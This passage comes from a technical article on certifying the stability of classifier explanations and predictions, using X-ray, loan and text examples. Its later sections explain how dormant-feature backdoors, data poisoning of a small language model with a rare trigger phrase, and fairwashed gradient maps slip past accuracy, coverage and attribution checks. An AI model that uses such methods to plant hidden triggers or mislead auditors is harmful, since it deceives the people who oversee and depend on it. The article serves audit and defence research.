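With p_A = 0.8, p_B = 0.1 and λ = 1/8, r is 2.8, so revealing any two features will not change the class. With λ = 1/2, r is 0.7, so the guarantee does not cover revealing even one feature. The same formula, applied to the full picture's probabilities, gives the number of features one can hide from it without changing its class. To link that result to the explanation, one also has to check that the explanation alone gets the same class as the full picture.

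Multiplying by zeros and ones keeps hidden features hidden, whereas adding Gaussian noise to a mask would give them small non-zero weights and let their values reach the model. Xue and colleagues also link the masks for different features so that only 64 distinct masks are possible. The model can average over all of them, so the guarantee involves no sampling error.

The experiments tested a vision transformer on ImageNet photographs divided into 64 patches, with explanations from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. The guarantees were larger for hiding patches from the full picture than for revealing patches, because the classifier is more confident when more of the picture is visible. Attacks on 250 pictures suggested that the true radii often reached half of the picture, so the proven radii are quite conservative. For λ = 1/8, the formula can't give a radius above 4 of the 64 patches,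 even for a perfectly confident classifier. Stronger smoothing gives larger radii but lowers accuracy, especially for ResNet50, an older convolutional network.

### Masking is a different threat from a faint change

The linear classifier s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ shows that an explanation can be stable under masking even when small changes to all features can flip the class. At (0.1, 0.05), the second feature alone gives a score of 0.2, and revealing the first raises it to 0.5. The class is "pneumonia" in both cases, so the explanation {x₂} is stable. Yet, as before, an attacker can flip the class by moving x a distance of slightly more than 0.1.

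A certificate that the prediction won't change under small changes to the input doesn't cover masking either. Hiding a white pixel changes its value from 1 to 0, which takes the picture far outside the usual perturbation ball.

The theorem of Xue and colleagues concerns only hiding and revealing patches, but the smoothed model also resists one real attack. Suppose an attacker replaces r patches of the full picture with anything. A random mask keeps at least one of these patches with probability at most rλ, so each class probability changes by at most rλ. The radius for hiding patches is therefore also a certified radius for the smoothed prediction under this attack, apart from exact ties. It doesn't guarantee that SHAP will select the same patches afterwards. It is also useless against a faint change to the whole X-ray, because such a change alters all 64 patches.

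### Sampling the masks instead of covering them all

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, measure how often the prediction holds rather than whether it holds in the worst case. Their stability rate is the share of masks, among those revealing up to r further features, that leave the class unchanged. They estimate it by drawing these masks at random and running the classifier on each. This works for the original model, whereas the earlier guarantee applied only to the smoothed one.

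To estimate the rate to within η with an error probability of at most δ, it is enough to draw

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2η²)

masks. For η = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that is 150 masks, however many features the picture has. Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing can raise the rate with only a small loss of accuracy.

They offer a second test for what they call hard stability, which requires that no mask within the radius changes the class. If 459 random masks all keep the class, one can be 99 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of the masks would change it, which is weaker than hard stability.

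In a picture of 64 patches, 16 of which form the explanation, there are 18,473 ways to reveal up to three of the others. Allowing 1 per cent of these masks to be harmful still permits up to 184 harmful masks. Someone who reveals patches at random is unlikely to pick one of them, but an attacker would search for them.

### Regions where an explanation still fits

Another kind of explanation approximates the classifier near x with a simpler function. LIME, for example, fits a linear formula to the classifier's outputs on modified copies of x. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, ask how far from x such a formula remains accurate. They measure accuracy with a fidelity score and look for the largest w for which the score stays above a threshold θ whenever each feature changes by at most w.

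The algorithm needs only the classifier's outputs. It proposes a region, samples inputs in it, and compares the formula's output with the classifier's. If every sample passes, it tries a larger region, and if one fails, it tries a smaller one. The simplest version samples uniformly, while a more refined version concentrates on where fidelity has been lowest so far.

Suppose the worst fidelity in a region falls short of θ by at least η. For uniform sampling with Q samples, the probability of wrongly accepting the region is at most

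exp(−Q·F),

where F is the share of the region in which the fidelity is within η of its lowest value. If Q is 1,000 and F is 1 per cent, the limit is about 1 in 22,000. If F is 0.01 per cent, it is about 90 per cent. The guarantee is therefore weak against an attacker who looks for a tiny pocket of bad inputs, and for an unknown classifier F itself has to be estimated.

Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that certifying a prediction is a special case of certifying an explanation, where the explanation is a constant function. A trust region for a formula that varies can also guarantee the class if the formula approximates the margin closely enough. Suppose 3x₁ + 4x₂ stays within 0.1 of the true margin when each feature changes by up to 0.05 from the input (0.1, 0.05). The formula gives 0.5 at that input and can fall by at most 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 inside the region, to 0.15. The true margin is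 then at least 0.05, so the class can't change.

If the same accuracy held for changes of up to 0.06, the formula could fall to 0.08 and the true margin to −0.02. The explanation would still fit, but the class might flip. When the argument does work, its conclusion about the class is still subject to the uncertainty of the sampling. The result also concerns whether the old formula still fits at x', where LIME might produce a different one.

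### When the classifier computes the label from the explanation

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts that people understand, such as "cloudy patch" or "fluid around the lung". A second function, the label head, then computes the class from that list alone. If r(x) is the list and h is the label head,

f(x) = h(r(x)).

The list serves as the explanation, and the label can't change unless the list does.

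Suppose every concept is either 0 or 1, and a proof shows that each one stays constant throughout the perturbation ball. The label head then receives the same input everywhere in the ball, so the label is constant too. This is a joint certificate in which the explanation doesn't change at all. Its radius is the smallest certified radius among the concepts. If the proofs use randomized smoothing, the label head has to receive the smoothed concepts, and the error probabilities add up. With 112 concepts and an error probability of 0.001 each, the total could reach 0.112.

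The prediction can be certified without certifying every concept. If the proof fails for two concepts, one can run the label head on their four possible combinations, with the other concepts fixed. If all four give the same class, the prediction is certified, even though part of the explanation may change.

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats explanations that change under harmless disturbances as unreliable, even when the predictions remain correct. It therefore measures concept stability separately, as the number of concepts active both before and after a disturbance divided by the number active in either case. Across 15 kinds of image corruption, the new model scored about 0.3 higher on average than the baseline on this scale from 0 to 1. These scores measure stability under accidental damage but do not certify it.

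Many concept models use continuous scores, and for these the argument needs a bound on the label head. Suppose the software displays a concept as present when its score exceeds 0.5, and the label is "pneumonia" when two scores add up to more than 1.3. If an attack moves the scores from (0.9, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.55), both concepts are still displayed, so a certificate for the displayed list would still hold. But the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.25, and the label is no longer "pneumonia".

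A proof that neither score can move by more than 0.08 would prevent this, because the sum would stay at 1.34 or above. For a linear label head with weights w_i and scores that can move by at most δ_i, the label is safe as long as

margin > Σ |w_i|·δ_i.

The weights here are those of the margin, and the condition must hold for every rival class.

### What concept models gain in practice

Earlier studies disagreed about whether concept bottlenecks make classifiers more robust. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace the disagreement to the studies' different attacks and measures of success. They compared concept models with ordinary classifiers built on the same ResNet-50 network, using bird photographs and images from ten everyday classes.

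Zhang and colleagues certified the labels against two attacks that act on an image generator rather than directly on pixels. One slightly changes the generator's numerical code, which alters the picture smoothly. The other reverses some of the concepts from which the generator draws the picture. To certify the labels, they added Gaussian noise to the code and randomly flipped the concepts.

On the birds, the ordinary classifier generally had higher accuracy and larger certified radii when the noise affected the code. When the noise affected the concepts, the concept model's certified radius was similar or smaller. On the ten everyday classes, both models kept 100 per cent accuracy and had almost identical radii under noise on the code, so that test was too easy to separate them.

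Without smoothing, the concept model changed its label more often on the birds at every attack strength, but only the difference for five reversed concepts remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Under deliberate attacks, the concept model was more robust to changes in the code and less robust to changes in the concepts.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the distance the classifier's own concept scores moved was a better predictor of a label change than the number of concepts that flipped in the generated picture. This fits the need to bound the label head, since continuous scores can move a long way without crossing a threshold, and a flipped concept may have little weight in the decision.

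These certificates cover the label but allow the classifier's concept list to change, so they aren't joint certificates. The tests used only generated pictures on which both models had agreed, and concept layers that the researchers had added to an already trained network. The certificates don't cover an attacker who alters the pixels of a real X-ray. A joint certificate against that attacker would have to bound the concept scores over all small changes to the pixels, and then bound the label head's output over the resulting range of scores.

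## What a joint certificate leaves unproved

Suppose the doctor's software has a joint certificate, so neither the diagnosis nor the map can change for any picture within an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 of the original. She still doesn't know whether the diagnosis is right or whether the map shows what the network relied on.

### The certified class may be wrong

A prediction certificate puts a lower limit on the distance from the input to the nearest change of class. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Et Tu Certifications* that this also applies to a picture that an attacker has already altered. The linear classifier s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ has a score of 0.5 at x = (0.1, 0.05) and a safe distance of 0.1. An attacker who moves the input by 0.2 straight across the boundary reaches (−0.02, −0.11), where the score is −0.5. The classifier now predicts "no pneumonia", again with a safe distance of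 0.1. The map is (3, 4) everywhere, so the altered input has a joint certificate as good as the original's.

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) states the general result as a theorem. A certificate of a given size can belong to a correct class or an incorrect one, so its existence doesn't show whether anyone has attacked the input. The paper's example is a classifier that gives the same class a probability of 0.75 on every input, so every input gets a certificate.

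A certificate is more informative if the doctor knows a limit on how much an attacker could have changed the picture. If nobody could have changed it by as much as 0.1, and the picture she receives has a certified radius of 0.1, then the classifier gives the untouched picture the same class. But the certificate can't establish that limit, and in the linear example the attacker moved the input by 0.2.

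Even without an attacker, a certificate can guarantee a mistake. Suppose the only sign of pneumonia is a faint patch of 100 pixels, each 0.01 brighter than the lung around it. Erasing the patch changes the image by √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1, which is inside a ball of radius 0.101. A joint certificate for that ball proves that the network gives the same diagnosis with and without the patch, so one of the two diagnoses must be wrong. The map also stays within its tolerance, even though the feature it should highlight is gone.

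In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to inputs that certifiably robust models were provably robust to, but that changed the class according to human labellers. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models less accurate on these altered inputs. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers to set the radius carefully for the same reason. A larger certified radius is an improvement only if the right answer stays the same throughout the ball.

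### A stable map may be uninformative

A program that ignores the X-ray and always highlights the middle of the picture has a perfect explanation certificate. Combining that certificate with a prediction certificate for the network gives a joint certificate, even though the program's map is worthless.

Anani and colleagues found something close to this in practice. They computed maps at the last spatial layer of ResNet-18 with plain gradients and with guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients on the way back through the network. Both methods produced nearly constant, grid-like maps. When Anani and colleagues increased the noise to raise the certified radius from 0.10 to 0.17 and then 0.22, most methods lost certified pixels, but these two didn't. Yet these were the two gradient methods that did no better than chance in the grid test.

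Anani and colleagues attribute the pattern to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. In ResNet-18, averaging is a more likely cause. The network averages each feature map over all positions after its last spatial layer, so every position has the same gradient. If all values tie, the labels depend on how the program breaks ties. That would also explain why, in the paper's examples, these two methods had every pixel certified as unimportant, even though with K at 50 per cent, half of the pixels should have been labelled important on every noisy copy.

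The deletion test is meant to detect unfaithful maps. It blackens the certified important pixels in steps, starting with the strictest K, and records the network's confidence after each step. At the last layer, the first step flipped the prediction for most methods, so the test does little to distinguish them.

The two uninformative methods also caused steep falls at the last layer. Anani and colleagues attribute this to deletion artefacts. A photograph covered with a grid of black marks is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's confidence may collapse even if the marks cover nothing important.

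Another weakness of the test is that it deletes only certified pixels. If a method has almost no certified pixels, as with integrated gradients at the input layer, deleting them barely lowers the classifier's confidence, however faithful the uncertified map may be. The score therefore depends on the map's stability as well as its faithfulness.

Deleting the same pattern of pixels in a different position, as a control, would help with both problems. If confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.20 when the certified pixels are deleted, and to 0.25 in the control, nearly all of the fall comes from the pattern, and the map has identified very little. The test should also run on the smoothed model if the doctor sees that model's diagnosis.

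### Changes that the ball leaves out

Both proofs cover only inputs within the ball, and some harmless changes move an input far outside it. Cullen and colleagues give rotations and shifts as examples. Shifting a 224 by 224 pixel greyscale X-ray sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a doctor. But if neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.02, the shift has an ℓ2 size of about 224 × 0.02 = 4.5, which is 44 times a radius of 0.101.

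The certificates also hold only for the network they were computed on, so the hospital needs new ones if it retrains the network. A dishonest owner is a harder problem, because they can build a network with a misleading map and obtain genuine certificates for it.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved how far the owner can change a classifier's gradient map without changing its outputs on real data. Real data fill only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. Training determines the classifier's outputs there, but does not fix its slope in directions that lead away from the data. If the data vary in only d of D directions, then for any target map there is a classifier with the same outputs on the data and a gradient map that matches the target with a mean squared error of at most d/D, when map entries are scaled to lie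 between −0.5 and 0.5. For pictures of 784 pixels that vary in 15 directions, the bound is about 0.02.

Their loan example needs only arithmetic. A bank scores applicants by

s = 0.9g + 0.1i,

where g is 1 for men and −1 for women, and i is income. The gradient map (0.9, 0.1) exposes the discrimination. The bank now adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is t = 0.4i for every applicant, and adds 1000(0.4i − t) to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the map becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender looks negligible beside income and taxes. Because the model is linear, this misleading map never changes, and its explanation certificate has an infinite radius.

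Anders and colleagues also trained image networks to copy an original network's outputs while producing a chosen map. Their remedy is to keep only the part of the map that points along the data. For both versions of the bank's model, that part is about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), so gender ranks first again. The remedy works only if the auditor knows where the data lie.

### Two models with the same predictions

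In their August 2026 preprint, *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis use a similar construction to argue that no check on predictions can replace a check on explanations. They define a prediction-side certificate as any quantity that depends only on the inputs, true labels and predictions in the certification data. One example is accuracy. Another is conformal coverage, which is how often the right class is in the set returned by a system that predicts a set of classes instead of a single one.

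Their separation theorem says that there are two models, f and f', for which every such quantity is identical, while their sensitivity maps differ by as much as one likes and f' is less accurate in use by any chosen margin below one half. The proof adds a dormant feature v, which is zero throughout the certification data. Model f gives v no weight, and f' is the same except for a weight W:

s_f'(x) = s_f(x) + W·v.

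On the certification data the extra term is always zero, so the predictions agree exactly, but the gradients differ by W in the entry for v. If the classifier later receives inputs with v = 1, the extra term can flip their class. A hidden backdoor works this way, with v as the trigger.

Shakhovska and colleagues checked the theorem on a constructed problem with five informative features, weighted 2.0, −1.5, 1.2, −1.0 and 0.8, and planted a weight of 8 on a dormant feature, a column of zeros. Both models had accuracy 0.824 and coverage 0.882. When the dormant feature became active, the accuracy of f' fell to 0.41.

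The reported fidelity, meaning the cosine similarity between a model's average sensitivities and those of a trusted reference model, fell from 1.00 to 0.19. The weights given would produce 3.05/8.56 = 0.36, so the fitted weights must have been smaller or the planted one larger. The theorem doesn't depend on this difference. Low fidelity in this sense doesn't make the explanation unfaithful, because the gradient map of f' accurately describes f'. The auditor needs the reference model to know that the weight on v shouldn't be there.

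The theorem has an approximate version for features that are nearly dormant. In a test where v had a standard deviation of up to 0.1 on the certification data, the two models' coverage differed by less than 0.005.

The experiments on real text give weaker support for the explanation check. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which messages from Telegram war channels people would forward widely, and planted a rare phrase in some training messages. As they raised the poisoned share of the widely forwarded class from 0 to 80 per cent, the attack's success rate rose from 28 to 88 per cent. Coverage stayed at 0.90, and accuracy on validation data containing the phrase rose from 0.73 to 0.89.

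The sensitivity profile drifted from the reference by 0.10 at the start and 0.18 at the end. The paper's limit for acceptable drift is 0.20, so every poisoned model would have passed. At a poisoned share of 15 per cent, the attack already succeeded 66 per cent of the time, but the drift had risen by less than 0.01.

A similar attack on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time at the higher poisoning levels. Neither clean-data coverage, which barely changed, nor integrated gradients computed on clean texts revealed the trigger. Shakhovska and colleagues report this as a limit of their framework. Integrated gradients misses the trigger because it multiplies each slope by the feature's distance from the baseline, which is zero when the trigger is absent. In a linear model, the Shapley value of feature j, w_j(x_j − x̄_j), is also zero for a dormant feature,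 because both x_j and the feature's average, x̄_j, are zero.

### Where the separation theorem stops

Shakhovska and colleagues list certified adversarial robustness among the prediction-side guarantees that the theorem covers, but their own definition excludes it. A prediction certificate applies to every point in a ball around x, including points where v is not zero, which the certification data don't contain.

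The two linear models illustrate the difference. Without the planted weight, the gradient has a length of 3.05, so a clean input with a score of 2 is 2/3.05 = 0.65 from the boundary. With the planted weight, the length is 8.56 and the distance falls to 0.23. The auditor can detect the difference without seeing the weights by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to all features, including v. The first model keeps its class on 90 per cent of the noisy copies and the second on only 68 per cent.

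This also weakens the paper's conclusion that nobody can certify a model against this kind of failure before deployment without access to its internals. The conclusion holds if the auditor only observes predictions on given data. An auditor who chooses the inputs can set v to 1 and see the class change, although in a network with thousands of features she would first have to find v.

The argument still applies when the dormant feature stays inactive throughout the ball. Suppose the planted term is 8·ReLU(2v − 1), which is zero until v exceeds 0.5 and reaches 8 at v = 1. The two models then have the same classes and gradients on every ball of radius below 0.5 around a clean input, so their joint certificates within that radius and their gradient maps at clean inputs are also the same. Neither the prediction check nor the explanation check detects the planted term. The same happens if the certificate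 covers only changes to the pixels and v is a field in the patient's record, or if it covers two changed words and the trigger has three.

| Check on clean inputs | Planted term 8v | Planted term 8·ReLU(2v − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and coverage | No difference | No difference |
| Distance to the boundary, for a score of 2 | Falls from 0.65 to 0.23 | No difference within 0.5 |
| Stability of the gradient map within 0.2 | No difference | No difference |
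| Gradient map compared with a trusted model's | Reveals the weight of 8 | No difference |
| Shapley values or integrated gradients | No difference | No difference |

A report that states only whether a certificate passed can also hide the difference. At a radius of 0.2, the clean input with a score of 2 passes under both linear models. The gradient map of f' is constant, so f' gets a joint certificate at that radius despite the planted weight.

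A prediction certificate limits how far an owner can distort the map. For a man with an income of 1, the bank's score is 1. If the bank adds 1000(0.4i − t), the gradient's length is about 1,077 and he is less than 0.001 from the boundary, so almost any useful certificate would fail. If it adds 9(0.4i − t) instead, the map is (0.9, 3.7, −9), which still ranks gender last. But he is now 0.102 from the boundary, so the bank could truthfully report a joint certificate with a radius of 0.1.

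### What a report of a certified explanation should state

A reader can judge a certified explanation only if the report identifies what the proofs cover and includes some evidence about what they don't. The table gives an example for X-ray software, with invented figures.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model certified | Majority vote of one fixed network over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.15; chance of a wrong certificate at most 0.002 per picture |
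| Perturbation ball | ℓ2 radius of 0.10 over all pixels; shifts, rotations and changes to the patient's record not covered |
| Class explained | The class that wins the vote, chosen again for each altered picture |
| Measure of change | No certified pixel may switch between important and unimportant |
| Share with both certificates | 50 per cent of test pictures; 43 per cent with both and the right diagnosis |
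| Faithfulness test | Deleting the certified important pixels lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.30; the same pattern elsewhere lowers it to 0.75 |

Whether a radius is large depends on the dataset. Cullen and colleagues observe that a ball of radius 2 might contain every other picture in one dataset and none in another. A report could give the distance to the nearest picture with a different true diagnosis. It should also explain why no change inside the ball ought to alter the correct diagnosis, because erasing the faint shadow could alter it and the dataset may not include that version of the picture.

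The share of pictures with both certificates has to be counted picture by picture, because the two separate shares only set limits on it. The share that also has the right diagnosis matters because a classifier that gives every picture the same diagnosis could have both certificates on 100 per cent of them.

Shakhovska and colleagues propose a similar record for each automated assessment. It gives limits on coverage, fidelity and stability, states whether conditions match those under which the system was tested, and specifies an action, such as handing the case to a person when one of the tests fails. Specifying an action would be useful here, because half of the X-rays in the example have no joint certificate, and the doctor needs to know what the software does with them.

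Publishing individual radii requires more caution than publishing the overall shares. An attacker who knows a certified radius can skip the changes within it, which are certain to fail, and start searching further out. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A hospital could publish the shares for its test pictures and show the radius for a particular X-ray only to the doctor reading it.
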